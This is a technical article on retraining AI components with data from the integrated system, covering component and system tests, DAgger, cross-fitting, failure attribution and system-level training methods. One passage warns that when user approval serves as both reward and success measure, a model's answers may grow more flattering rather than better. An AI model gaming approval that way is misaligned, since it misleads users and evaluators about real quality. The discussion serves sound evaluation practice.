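# Retraining AI components on data from the integrated system, and the feedback this creates between component tests and system tests

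## Components, systems and the two levels of testing

Many AI products consist of several parts. A driving system may have one model that detects objects and another that plans a path around them. An office assistant may have a search model, a language model and a lot of ordinary software connecting them. A *component* is a part that engineers can train or replace separately, usually a single machine-learning model. The *integrated system* includes all the components, ordinary software and people working together on the real task. As it runs, it produces *system data*, which includes its inputs, the outputs that pass from one component to the next, the outcomes and users' reactions.

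*Retraining* a component means training it again on new or additional data and replacing the old version with the result. When the new data comes from the integrated system, engineers need to know when retraining is worth doing and how to do it. They also need to know how it changes the behaviour of the component and the system around it, and how to validate the new version when the results of earlier system tests have already shaped its training.

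### A retriever and a reader

A simple question-answering system has two components, a retriever and a reader. The retriever searches a large collection of documents and returns the passages most likely to hold the answer. The reader takes the question and those passages and produces an answer. The retriever is *upstream* of the reader because the reader uses its output, and the reader is *downstream* of the retriever. Chatbots that look things up before replying have the same structure, with a large language model as the reader. This is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

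A *component test* checks one component alone, on a fixed set of inputs with known answers. Testers might count how often the answer appears in the retriever's top five documents. They might test the reader by giving it questions, each with the right passage, and counting correct answers. A *system test* checks the whole system on its task by giving it questions and scoring only its final answers.

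Component tests and system tests can give very different results. Chen, Fisch and colleagues (2017), in *Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions*, built an early system of this type over five million Wikipedia articles. On questions from a standard reading-comprehension dataset, at least one of the five articles their retriever returned contained the answer 77.8% of the time. Their reader, given the right paragraph, matched the expected answer exactly on 69.5% of questions. If the two rates multiplied, the assembled system would get about 54% of questions right, but it got 27.1%.

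Chen and colleagues attributed much of the drop to the questions, which people had written while looking at a particular paragraph and which became ambiguous without it. But the component tests were also easier than the full task. When the system was given the right article but not the paragraph, it reached 49.4%. The retriever was counted as successful whenever the answer's text appeared anywhere in the five articles it returned, even if they were irrelevant. For example, one question asks how many provinces the Ottoman Empire had in the 17th century. The answer is 32, a number that appears in many articles that don't mention Ottoman provinces.

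*R*(*q*) denotes the passages that the retriever returns for question *q*, and *A*(*q*, *p*) denotes the reader's answer given passages *p*. The reader's component test estimates how often *A*(*q*, *p\**) is correct, where *p\** is a passage that a person picked. The system test estimates how often *A*(*q*, *R*(*q*)) is correct. Both tests use the same reader but give it different inputs. A reader trained only on hand-picked passages is therefore subject to *distribution shift*, which means that the inputs it receives in use differ from those it was trained on.

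### Why passing component tests is not enough

Ordinary software has levels of testing too. ASTQB's *2.2 Test Levels and Test Types*, part of a standard syllabus for software testers, lists five. The first three are component testing (which programmers usually call unit testing), component integration testing, which checks how parts work together, and system testing. In a project that runs in strict sequence, finishing one level is often one of the conditions for starting the next. AI testing has borrowed the scheme. CDAO (2024), the US Defense Department's office for digital technology and AI, has separate frameworks for testing a model and for testing its integration into a system.

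Lower-level tests matter more in software, because a module can have an exact specification. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) uses the example of a program that prepares tax returns. One module computes income, another computes deductions and a third writes the form. For any input, each module's output is either right or wrong, and if every module is right, so is the return. A programmer can replace the deductions module without studying the other two, as long as the new one meets the same specification.

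Nobody can write such a specification for a model that captions photographs, which is why people use machine learning for the job. Engineers instead score the model on a sample of cases. Chandrasekaran, Cody and colleagues (2023), in *Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems*, point out that software has to pass every test in its suite, while a model only has to clear a threshold that an engineer chooses. Components with the same score are not necessarily interchangeable. Two retrievers that each succeed on 78% of questions may fail on different ones and return different irrelevant passages, and a reader model that copes with one retriever's errors may struggle with the other's. Kästner and colleagues qualify the contrast with software by noting that most real software has informal or partial specifications, and that its modules interfere with each other too.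 Still, a programmer can in principle work out what a tax module should do for any input, while people may disagree about whether even a single caption is right.

How well a component test predicts the system test result depends on what the component test measures. Retrieval recall goes up when the retriever returns more passages. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI (2026)* describes this as a common mistake, since the extra passages are often only marginally relevant and make the generated answers worse. Even a real improvement in a component may produce a smaller improvement in the system. In *Is Retriever Merely an Approximator of Reader? (2020)*, a better retriever raised the accuracy of final answers by much less than it raised the retrieval score.

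Song, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Less is More for RAG*, looked directly for a connection between retrieval scores and answer scores. On 2,724 questions, they kept the language model fixed and varied only how the system ordered and filtered five retrieved passages. They scored retrieval with NDCG, which rewards a ranking for placing relevant passages near the top, and answers with F1, which measures word overlap with a reference answer. When the language model received only the top passage, a better ranker raised NDCG from 0.052 to 0.092 and F1 from 0.176 to 0.221. When the model received all five, the same ranker still improved NDCG, but F1 stayed at about 0.23. Reordering five passages changes little if the model reads all five anyway, so the flat F1 is not very surprising. The results for the filter that Song and colleagues propose are more informative. This filter discards passages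 that do not make the language model more certain of its output. Its stricter setting had the lowest retrieval score and the highest answer score in both the one-passage and five-passage tests.

*Beyond Relevance* (Samuel, Yates and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result, using a measure of how many of the facts needed for a complete report appear in the retrieved documents. Across 15 text retrieval set-ups, those that retrieved more of the needed facts tended to produce reports that covered more of them. The correlation was weaker in pipelines that search repeatedly, where the language model can adapt its queries to make up for a poor retriever. A retrieval test can therefore partly stand in for a system test if it measures what the downstream component needs and the pipeline is fairly simple.

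Some choices have no right answer at the component level. *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems* (Gravara, Stanisic and Nastic, 2026) describes a question-answering system that sends easy questions to a small local model and hard ones to a commercial model. Retrieving five passages worked best when a strict threshold sent most questions to the commercial model, but fifteen worked best with a loose threshold, so no test of the retriever alone could have settled the number. Engineers use the term *entanglement* when changing one component alters how well the others work.

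Component tests are still needed alongside system tests. *RAG-TESTER (2026)* points out that the accuracy of final answers alone can obscure where in the pipeline a failure began.

### One turn of the cycle

Suppose a team has built a retriever and a reader and wants to improve them with system data. One full turn runs as follows.

1. The team trains the retriever and the reader separately, each on its own examples.
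2. It runs a component test on each.
3. It connects the two and runs a system test.
4. The system gets a question wrong. Asked about the Ottoman provinces, it answers 81, the number of provinces in modern Turkey. The team logs the question, the retrieved passages and the answer.
5. An engineer reads the log, sees that every passage concerned modern Turkey, and decides that the retriever is at fault.
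6. The team pairs the question with the right article and adds the pair to the retriever's training data.
7. It retrains the retriever, leaves the reader alone, and repeats the retriever's component test.
8. It reconnects the two and repeats the system test. If the result is good enough, the new retriever goes into use. If not, the team goes back to step 4.

Up to step 4, the system test has not influenced either component. At step 5 the failure determines which component will change, and at step 6 it enters the training data. If the team also adds the Ottoman question to the retriever's component test, to guard against the same mistake, the failure affects the test at step 7 too. The feedback at step 8 is less obvious. A team that tries ten retrained retrievers and keeps the one with the best system score has used the system test to choose a component, even if no test question entered the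 training data.

Steps 7 and 8 are both necessary. Chandrasekaran and colleagues call for engineers who retrain one of several models to check that the new model works by itself and that it does not harm the behaviour of the others. They found that practitioners may retest the entire system after changing a single model, which is slow, and they knew of no better published method for systems with several models.

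*Adaptive Data Flywheel* (Shukla, Knowles and colleagues, 2025) describes one turn of this cycle in an internal assistant that serves more than 30,000 employees at the chip company NVIDIA. The assistant's router decides which of seven specialised sources should handle a question. In three months, users gave 495 answers a thumbs-down, and the team traced 26 of these to the router. For example, the router had sent a question about vacation days in Canada to the source on public holidays, when the answer was in company policies. The team added 32 corrected examples to 729 existing ones, removed duplicates, and trained a much smaller model on 60% of the result. On the remaining 40%, this model matched the old router's 96% accuracy in about a third of the time. This test measured only the router, and even a perfect router could have prevented at most about one in twenty of the complaints about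 the whole system.

### Four uses of the same record

A log entry from the question-answering system might contain a question, five passages, an answer and a thumbs-down. Engineers can use an entry like this in four ways.

They can use it as *new inputs*. Unlike hand-picked paragraphs, the five passages are a sample of what the reader actually receives. Chen and colleagues did something close to this. They ran their retriever on questions with known answers, kept the paragraphs that contained the answer, and trained the reader on them. Accuracy rose from 27.1% to 28.4% on the original questions and from 24.5% to 34.3% on a set about films. They thought the additional questions from the same subject area explained most of the gain, so the figures do not measure how much realistic passages helped on their own.

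Engineers can turn a thumbs-down into a *label*, a correct output for the component to imitate, if someone supplies the correction, for example an expert who names the article that the retriever should have found. Without a correction, they can still use the thumbs-down as a *reward*, a number that training tries to increase. A reward is easier to collect but contains less information, because it marks the answer as bad without showing what a good one would have been or which component caused the problem. Finally, engineers can store the question with its correct answer as a *test case* and run it against every later version.

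Using one record for two of these purposes can make a test score misleading. If a question is both a label and a test case, the component can pass by memorising it. Suppose a reader answers 70% of unfamiliar questions correctly and 100% of those it trained on. If a fifth of the test questions also appear in the training data, its score will be 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 100 = 76%, and the extra six points bring no benefit to users who ask new questions. A similar problem arises when user approval is both the reward and the measure of success. Approval may rise because the answers improved or because they became more flattering, and an evaluator cannot tell which from the score.

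Training and test data can overlap even when they share no examples. The NVIDIA assistant also has a component that rephrases questions before the search, and Shukla and colleagues retrained it too. They reviewed 250 of the complaints, found ten faulty rephrasings and selected four. A large language model then generated 5,000 artificial examples from those four, and the team split them into sets for training, validation and testing. Accuracy on the test set was 77.5%, against 73.8% for the older and larger model. Because the test examples came from the same four failures as the training examples, the gain is decent evidence that the new model handles variations on those failures, but weak evidence of how it will handle whatever employees ask next. A cleaner check would use a *sealed test set*, made of cases that have influenced no training or design decision.

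### Joint training and continual learning

Retraining one component differs from two other practices that use data from the whole system. In the notation above, retraining the reader changes *A* and leaves *R* fixed. *Joint end-to-end training* changes both, using the error in the final answer to adjust each of them. Chen and colleagues named this as future work in 2017, and the survey *Retrieving and Reading (2021)* describes several systems that had since done it. In *You Only Need One Model for Open-domain Question Answering (2021)*, for example, the retrieval part learns from both the reader's errors and its own retrieval objective. Joint training requires the error signal to pass mathematically through the entire system. Gravara and colleagues note that this is not possible in many products because they include discrete steps, such as choosing which model receives a question.

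In *continual learning in use*, a component keeps updating as new data arrives, with no separate release. Retraining instead produces a new version that engineers can run on the same cases as the old one before anything changes for users. They need to compare the results case by case because, as Chandrasekaran and colleagues warn, a revised model can be more accurate overall and still get wrong some cases that its predecessor got right. Engineers call each such case a *regression*.

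## Training a component on the situations the system creates

The strongest argument for retraining on system data is that a component's training set often lacks the inputs it will receive inside the system. Changes in the outside world, such as new road layouts, cause some of this distribution shift, but the system also causes some. Upstream components make mistakes that no hand-picked example contains, and a component that acts repeatedly changes its own future inputs. If a self-driving car drifts half a metre to the left, its camera records the road from a position a careful human driver may never have been in.

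An *open-loop* test cannot detect this second problem, because the component's output does not affect its next input. In a *closed-loop* test, the output affects the next input because the car moves where the model steers it and the next image comes from its new position.

### How small errors compound

The theory comes from imitation learning, in which a model learns to copy an expert from recordings. The model, called a *policy*, chooses an action for each situation, or *state*. Plain imitation, or behaviour cloning, treats every recorded moment as a separate training example. Those examples all come from the expert's runs, but in use the policy has to act in the states that its own actions lead to.

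Suppose a policy independently makes the wrong choice at 1% of steps. Over 100 steps, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If the policy recovers immediately from each mistake, it averages one per run. But if the first mistake takes it into unfamiliar states and it never recovers, every remaining step may also be wrong.

In that worst case, the average number of steps lost grows with the square of the run's length. Let *T* be the number of steps, called the horizon, and ε the error rate on the expert's states. The chance that the first mistake happens at any particular step is at most ε, and a mistake at step *t* can spoil the remaining *T* − *t* + 1 steps. Summed over all steps, the average loss is at most ε*T*(*T* + 1)/2. With an error rate of 0.1%, a run of 100 steps loses about 5 steps on average and a run of 200 loses about 19, nearly four times as many.

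Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the general form of this result, which they credit to earlier work by Ross and Bagnell. If each step costs between 0 and 1, and *J* is the expected total cost of a run, then

*J*(policy) ≤ *J*(expert) + *T*²ε.

Some problems do show this quadratic growth. Ross and colleagues also demonstrated the difficulty in a racing game, where a simple controller learned from laps driven by a person to steer a kart on a track floating in space. More laps from the human driver did not reduce how often the kart fell off, because the laps were all very similar and contained few examples of how to recover.

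### DAgger, step by step

*Dataset aggregation*, or DAgger, trains a policy on the states its own behaviour leads to, with an expert supplying the right action for each.

1. The expert performs the task, and the team records each state along with the expert's action.
2. The team trains a first policy to copy those actions.
3. This policy performs the task, and the team records the states it reaches, including those that follow its mistakes.
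4. The expert labels each of those states with the action it would have taken there.
5. The team adds the new examples to all the earlier ones and trains the next policy on the whole set.
6. The team repeats steps 3 to 5 and keeps the policy that does best in validation.

In step 3, the expert can take over for a randomly chosen share of the time steps, which the team reduces each round. This helps when the first policies are so poor that they would mostly collect useless states. *On-policy data* is data generated by the version of the model being trained. DAgger's full dataset is only partly on-policy because it keeps examples from every earlier version.

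Under its assumptions, DAgger replaces the quadratic bound with a linear one:

*J*(policy) ≤ *J*(expert) + *uT*ε<sub>N</sub> + a constant.

Here ε<sub>N</sub> is the lowest average error that any one available policy could achieve on the states from all *N* rounds, and *u* is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The guarantee requires the number of rounds to grow roughly in proportion to *uT*, and the training method to do nearly as well over the rounds as the best single policy chosen in hindsight. It applies to the best policy in the sequence, which may not be the last. If even the expert cannot recover from a mistake, *u* can be as large as *T* and the quadratic growth returns.

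In the racing game, DAgger added one lap of data per round, and after 15 rounds the kart no longer fell off the track. A second experiment used Super Mario Bros., with a planning program as the expert. The planner always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so its recordings never included Mario standing right against one. The policy trained only on those recordings often got stuck there. The DAgger policies also got stuck at first, but the planner then labelled those states, and later versions learned to get free.

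Language-model agents face a similar problem, because an agent chooses each action from text that includes its earlier actions. In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) trained two small models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, to fix bugs in real software. At each turn either the small model or a larger teacher acted, and the teacher labelled every turn. The trained models solved 27.3% and 29.8% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of this skill, beating the best alternative tested by 3.9 and 3.6 points. The advantage over plain imitation was larger. The best alternative also trained on the small model's own runs, so the margins over it mostly reflect how DAgger mixes and labels the runs.

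A variant in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) needs fewer handovers. The small model begins a task, and the expert takes over partway through and finishes it, so its work shows how to continue from a history the small model produced.

### When demonstrations are enough

DAgger needs an expert who can label any state, and it needs somewhere safe to run a half-trained policy. It would be cheaper to collect more demonstrations, and Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that this can work better than the quadratic bound suggests. Their result has four conditions:

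- The expert always takes the same action in the same state.
- The model is capable of representing the expert's behaviour exactly.
- The model uses the same parameters at every step.
- Training uses the *log loss*, which penalises the model according to how little probability it gave to the expert's action. Language models normally train this way.

The policy's shortfall against the expert is then at most proportional to *R* log|Π|/*n*, where *n* is the number of demonstrations, |Π| is the number of candidate policies and *R* is the largest total reward a run can earn. If every step can earn up to one point, *R* equals the horizon *T*, so the bound grows only linearly with *T*.

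The proof compares whole runs instead of single steps. Until their first disagreement, the policy and the expert pass through the same states. So the chance that they disagree at some point is the same whichever of them is acting, and the expert's recordings are enough to estimate it. A run with a disagreement can lose at most *R*. With log loss, the chance of a disagreement falls in proportion to 1/*n*, however long the runs are.

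The older *T*² bound is still true, but it is based on the error rate per step. In runs of 100 steps, an error rate of 1% could mean one mistake in every run, or a hundred mistakes in one run out of a hundred. The bound has to cover the case of one mistake in every run, which is far worse if no run recovers from its mistake.

Foster and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions, no interactive method such as DAgger can improve on this result for every class of policies. In their experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, longer runs did not make the imitator worse relative to the expert. Longer sequences did make it worse on a task of closing brackets in the right order, apparently because the expert's behaviour became more complex and harder to represent.

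The conditions are demanding. If the expert's choices are partly random, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the horizon, though interaction does not remove this worst case. If the model cannot represent the expert, the performance lost to the remaining error can also grow with the square of the horizon. This may help explain why DAgger improved the software agents, which were much smaller than their teacher and probably could not copy it exactly.

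Physical control is harder still. Steering angles are continuous, so a learned angle will almost never match the expert's exactly, and the argument about the first disagreement fails at the first step. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that a smooth, deterministic policy's error in use can be exponentially larger in *T* than its error on the expert's data, even in a stable system, where small disturbances would otherwise die out. The result applies to every method that learns such a policy from the expert's recordings alone.

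Some methods can avoid this problem without interaction. Simchowitz and colleagues found that policies that commit to several actions at a time did better in simulation, and they proved that plain imitation works if the demonstrations cover a wide enough range of states. The case for training on a component's own states is therefore strongest in physical control with narrow demonstrations, and weaker for a language model that is large enough to copy its teacher and has plenty of examples.

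### Training on real upstream outputs

Many pipelines have no loop of this kind. For example, a retriever passes documents to a reader and the task ends. But hand-picked passages still differ from retrieved ones. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* by Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) describes a similar problem in driving systems with separately built parts, where a prediction module may forecast other vehicles' movements in a form that the planner cannot use well.

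In a handwriting recognition experiment by Ross and colleagues, a model read words one letter at a time, using its prediction of the previous letter to help identify the next. Its accuracy was 82% without any information about the previous letter, 83.6% when it was trained with the correct previous letter, and 85.5% when it was trained on its own previous predictions using DAgger. More than half of the total gain therefore came from training on the kind of inputs the model receives in use.

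Labels were easy to obtain in this case because if the model misreads the first letter of "cat", the second letter is still an "a". Likewise, in question answering, a bad set of passages does not change the correct answer. A team can therefore keep the known answers and train the downstream component on real upstream outputs, as Chen and colleagues did with their reader. In driving, however, the right steering angle depends on where the car has ended up, so each new state needs a new label.

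A component trained on an upstream component's outputs can learn to rely on them too much if both components trained on the same examples. Suppose a retriever ranks the right passage first for 95% of the questions it trained on but only 70% of new ones. A reader trained on the retriever's results for those training questions will learn to rely on the top passage almost every time, but that passage will be wrong for 30% of new questions.

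*Cross-fitting* avoids this. With 1,000 labelled questions and five groups, it works as follows.

1. The team divides the questions into five groups of 200.
2. It trains a temporary retriever on four groups and runs it on the fifth.
3. It repeats this until every group has been the one left out. Each question now has passages from a retriever that never trained on it.
4. It trains the reader on all 1,000 questions with these passages.
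5. It trains the final retriever on all 1,000 questions and connects it to the reader.

Each temporary retriever learned from only 800 questions, so its outputs are probably a little worse than the final retriever's. Closely related examples, such as questions about the same document or images from the same drive, also need to stay in one group, or the component will in effect have seen the answers. Chen and colleagues' question-answering system did not need cross-fitting because its retriever matched words by a fixed formula and had no training examples to memorise.

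Logs from a running system often make cross-fitting unnecessary at first. If users asked their questions after the retriever's training ended, the logged passages show how it handles unfamiliar questions. But if the team retrains the retriever on those logs and reruns it on the same questions to produce new data for the reader, the questions are no longer unfamiliar and cross-fitting is needed.

### Driving models that cannot turn

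Recent work on self-driving cars shows that the states a system creates can have a large effect. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether leading end-to-end models, which take in camera images and produce a path to drive, could make an ordinary turn of about 90 degrees at a junction. The benchmark has 269 turns from three simulators that reconstruct real scenes from driving logs: 99 from HUGSIM, 57 from AlpaSim and 113 from Odyssey.

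For an open-loop comparison, Gao and colleagues used NAVSIM, a popular benchmark that scores a four-second plan made from a single recorded moment. They selected moments when the human driver was about to turn by at least 30 degrees. The four models with a NAVSIM score produced successful plans in 86 to 95% of cases. In closed loop, the six released models they tested passed only 36% of turns on average, and the best result for any model on any simulator was 68%. The closed-loop test had more lenient rules, since it allowed a car to run a red light. A replay of the human drives passed 88 to 100% of turns, depending on the simulator.

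The open-loop test was easier partly because about half of its examples began with the car already turning. But the models also planned worse from positions they had reached themselves. Inside junctions, one model's plans went outside a one-metre corridor around the human driver's path in 2 to 3% of images recorded from the human's position. When the model drove the car, this rose to 12%.

Gao and colleagues traced many of the failures to small errors in the car's direction, using two experiments. In the first, they took turns that three models could complete and rotated the car by 4 degrees at the entrance to the junction. This made between a fifth and a third of the turns fail, depending on the model, but only when the car was rotated towards one side. Moving the car sideways by 5 centimetres had almost no effect. In the second, they took 71 failed turns and rotated each of the model's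 plans to correct the car's direction, typically by less than 2 degrees. This rescued 36 of the turns, compared with 3 for rotations of the same size in a random direction.

### What open-loop scores can predict

Other evidence is more favorable to open-loop tests. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, collected published scores for eight driving models on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark in a different simulator. The two benchmarks ranked the models in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 would be perfect agreement. An older open-loop measure, the distance between the planned path and the human's path, had no significant correlation with closed-loop scores across seven models. NAVSIM probably predicts closed-loop scores better because it checks for collisions, leaving the road and lack of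 progress.

With only eight models, a rough 95% interval for the correlation runs from about 0.5 to nearly 1. Closed-loop scores can also vary by about 5 points between runs of the same model. SafeDrive, a very cautious model, came third on NAVSIM but fifth in closed loop, where the benchmark penalises driving too slowly.

The result is compatible with LaWanle. A test can rank models roughly correctly without showing how often they will fail, and an overall driving score can hide a weakness at turns. The models that Wang and colleagues compared also differed widely, with closed-loop scores from 46 to 89. A team that retrains one component usually has to choose between two much more similar versions, and the study did not examine whether open-loop scores can distinguish between them.

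In *Rectify, Don't Regret*, Yadav, Bohn and Meisen (2026) trained two versions of a model that predicts a vehicle's path, one on recorded positions alone and the other also on positions that the model had reached by following its own predictions. The target was always the path that the vehicle had really taken, so nobody had to label the new positions. When the model made a single six-second prediction, the two versions performed about equally well on all three datasets. When it made a new prediction every half second, as it might in a real car, the version trained on its own positions had 17 to 35% fewer collisions and left the road 10 to 67% less often. A team that used only the single-prediction test would have had no reason to prefer that version.

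### Retraining 5% of a driving model

Gao and colleagues also tried to teach a model to turn at junctions. They started with the lane-keeping model from openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, which is not designed for such turns. They left the part that processes images unchanged and retrained the layers after it, which make up about 5% of the parameters.

The first stage used recordings of human driving and raised the pass rate on AlpaSim from 19% to 51%. The second used closed-loop DAgger. The model drove through 719 training scenes in AlpaSim, separate from the test scenes, and a program with access to the map labelled each position with a path back to the correct lane. This stage raised the pass rate to 76%. Over both stages, the pass rate also rose from 11% to 56% on Odyssey and from 3% to 47% on HUGSIM, although the closed-loop training used neither simulator. Collecting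 the closed-loop data took about 28 GPU-hours, and the final training run took about one.

Only part of the improvement came from training on the model's own states. The recordings of human drivers contributed more on AlpaSim than the closed-loop stage did, and that stage also added rules for controlling speed. Gao and colleagues therefore removed the parts of the closed-loop stage one at a time. Removing the speed rules left the number of turns passed about the same, but removing the examples from the model's own driving lowered its pass rate by 9 points on AlpaSim, 14 on Odyssey and 15 on HUGSIM. This is good evidence that such examples help and that the benefit carries over to other simulators. On Odyssey, however, most of the closed-loop stage's gain came from the model reaching more junctions. On turns that it reached both before and after this stage, the measured gain was only 2 points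 and could have been due to chance.

Small errors in direction caused many of the remaining failures, so Gao and colleagues pushed the car off course near junctions, labelled the way back, and trained the model further on this *recovery data*. A control version had the same amount of extra training but no new data. The recovery version completed 23 of the 27 turns on which they pushed the car, and the control completed 14. On ordinary turns, the recovery version did no better than the control on any of the three simulators, and its pass rate on HUGSIM was 17 points lower.

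The model had learned to depend more on one of its inputs, the planned route. In the recovery training the route was accurate, so following it was a good way to get back on course. On Odyssey, the route can be wrong by several metres at corners. Gao and colleagues retested the model on 12 Odyssey turns that it had driven cleanly before the recovery training. It managed only 2 with the usual route, but 11 with an accurate one.

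Models trained further with errors added to the route passed 8 to 9 points more of the Odyssey turns than the versions they had started from. A control trained for equally long without new data achieved most of the same gain. A retrained component may improve because it trained for longer, so comparing it only with the old version can overstate the benefit of the new data.

The benchmark also showed a more general dependence on particular simulators. Five of the models, including the retrained one, had a "home" simulator on which their developers had trained them or reported results. These models passed an average of 64% of turns in their home simulators and 36% in the other two. (The six released models also averaged 36%, but that is a separate figure.) Some developers may have chosen the version that scored best in its home simulator, which is a form of overfitting to a test even if the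 model never trained on the test scenes. A team that collects system data in one simulator can check for this by keeping a second simulator out of both training and model selection.

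## Choosing which component to retrain, and when

An engineer who reads a log and blames the retriever for a wrong answer is partly guessing. A better reader model might have found the answer in the same passages, and the existing one might have failed even with better passages. A team can test the guess by correcting one component's output, rerunning everything downstream and checking whether the final result improves.

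### Correcting one part and rerunning the system

In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016) had people make the corrections. They studied a system that captions photographs. A visual detector lists words for what the photograph shows. A language model, which does not see the photograph, turns the words into 500 likely captions, and a reranker picks the one that fits the photograph best. The experiment had four steps.

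1. Paid online workers rated the system's captions for 1,000 photographs.
2. Other tasks asked workers to correct one component's output, for example by removing objects from the detector's list or adding missing ones.
3. The researchers put the corrected output back into the system and ran the remaining components.
4. Workers rated the new captions.

Workers found 57.8% of the original captions satisfactory. The share rose to 68.0% with a corrected detector, 59.3% with a corrected language model, 73.6% with a corrected reranker and 86.9% with all three. The system's designers had expected the detector to matter more than the reranker.

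These figures are closer to upper limits than forecasts, since a retrained reranker will rarely choose as well as a person. They also depend on what the workers could change. Workers could remove ungrammatical or nonsensical captions from the language model's output but could not add good ones it had missed, so 59.3% probably understates the value of a better language model. Nushi and colleagues concluded that the language model also limited the gains from improving the detector. Correcting only the detector's list of activities left the share of satisfactory captions at 57.1%, slightly below its original level.

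The method works only if people can read and correct what passes between the components. Testing every correction on the 1,000 photographs cost $1,850, which is cheap compared with retraining the wrong component.

### Why blame does not add up to 100%

Suppose a question-answering system has failed on 100 questions. To simulate a perfect retriever, a person supplies the right passage. To simulate a perfect reader, a person gives the best answer that the retrieved passages support. (Simply writing in the correct answer would fix every failure and reveal nothing about the reader.) The results are:

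- 40 failures disappear only when the retriever is corrected.
- 30 disappear only when the reader is corrected.
- 20 disappear under either correction. The answer was in an obscure sentence, which a better reader would have understood and a clearer passage would have made unnecessary.
- 10 disappear only when both are corrected. The passages lacked the answer, and the reader would have misread the right passage anyway.

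Correcting the retriever removes 40 + 20 = 60 failures, and correcting the reader removes 30 + 20 = 50. The sum is 110 rather than 100 because it double-counts the 20 failures that either correction removes and omits the 10 that need both. If 5 failures had disappeared under either correction and 25 had needed both, the sum would have been 80. So a team that finds the retriever responsible for 60% of failures cannot conclude that the reader is responsible for the other 40%.

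The *Shapley value*, a formula from game theory, divides the failures between the components so that the shares add up to the total. It averages the number of failures each correction removes over every order in which the team could make the corrections. Correcting the retriever removes 60 failures if it comes first and 50 if it comes second, so its share is 55. The reader's share is 45. But a team choosing what to retrain first needs the number of failures each correction removes on its own, which is 60 for the retriever and 50 for the reader. If the team could make the retriever perfect, the reader would then have 40 failures left to fix, not 45 or 50.

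### Tracing failures automatically

Language models can do some of this work. In *CausalFlow* (2026), a language model proposes several small corrections to one step of a failed run, and the software reruns all the later steps after each correction. The step counts as responsible if any correction makes the run succeed. A step is therefore more likely to count as responsible when the model proposes more corrections, and a correction near the end may succeed just by supplying the right answer. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) instead has the original model generate a new output for the step and measures how the chance of success changes. It uses Shapley values where steps interact.

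Benchmarks for this task usually attribute each failure to a single step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines it as the earliest step whose error ultimately causes the failure. Using a single step makes scoring easy but cannot represent the 20 failures that either correction would fix. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) allows several steps to have caused a failure and combines annotations from more than one perspective.

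Even finding one faulty component is difficult. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), methods given the correct outcome identified the failing step about 30% of the time from the log alone, and 33% when they could also rerun parts of the system. They identified the right agent, meaning the component that took the step, in about two-thirds of cases. Agent accuracy matters more for retraining because teams retrain components rather than steps, but it is still too low to justify retraining on the evidence of one failure. Incomplete logs reduced step accuracy by 76% and agent accuracy by 22%, so teams need to record what passes between components before a failure occurs.

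### Turning the system's score into a training signal

A team can also use the final score to train components without diagnosing each failure. *Optimas* (Wu, Sarthi and colleagues, 2025) gives each component its own *local reward*, a learned estimate of how much the component's output will help the whole system.

1. They run the system up to the chosen component and sample two different outputs from it.
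2. They run the downstream components on each output, several times if the results vary, and average the final scores.
3. They train a reward model to prefer the output with the higher average.
4. They adjust the component to earn more of this reward, and keep the change only if the system's score improves on a small validation set.

If *r* is the local reward, *R* the system's score, and *y*₁ and *y*₂ two outputs for the same input, the aim is that

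*r*(*y*₁) ≥ *r*(*y*₂) implies E[*R* | *y*₁] ≥ E[*R* | *y*₂],

where E is the average over whatever happens downstream. The reward goes out of date when any component changes, because passages that helped the old reader may not help the new one. Wu and colleagues therefore update it with fresh comparisons after each change.

Optimas requires a final score that software can compute and downstream components that it can rerun. Across five systems, it beat the best alternative by an average of 11 to 12% in relative terms, with gains ranging from 1.8% on medical questions to 22.1% on searches of a biomedical database. The local rewards picked the more useful of two outputs 78% of the time. GPT-4o, a general language model given 20 examples, did so 49.5% of the time, no better than chance. The theory guarantees, under some conditions, that the process settles where no change to a single component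 would help, so the 10 failures that need both corrections could remain indefinitely.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Compound AI Systems via System-level DPO*, train from comparisons between complete runs. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, raises the probability of a preferred output relative to a rejected one. Their version, SysDPO, applies this to the entire chain. If a language model turns request *x* into captions *c*, and an image generator turns those into pictures *z*, the probability of the run is

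*p*(*c*, *z* | *x*) = *p*₁(*c* | *x*) × *p*₂(*z* | *c*).

A preference between two runs can then adjust both models, even though nobody rated the captions. The method assumes the team can calculate or approximate each component's output probabilities. It also requires the intermediate outputs, which users rarely see and most preference datasets omit. A second variant samples plausible intermediate outputs instead.

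The task was to draw three pictures in which some quality, such as brightness, steadily increased. Training both models raised the share of sets in the right order from 32% to 73%. Training only the language model achieved 65%, and training only the image generator 38%, so most of the gain came from training the language model. Generating four sets with the untrained system and keeping the best one achieved 67%, but required more computation for every request.

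*TextResNet* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) passes written criticism backwards through the system and uses it to revise each component's instructions, without changing the models' weights. At each component, a language model decides whether the fault is local, came from upstream, or both. If the fault is purely local, the criticism stops there, so that it does not change upstream components. Each component also adds its work to a shared record instead of overwriting earlier work, which therefore remains available as evidence.

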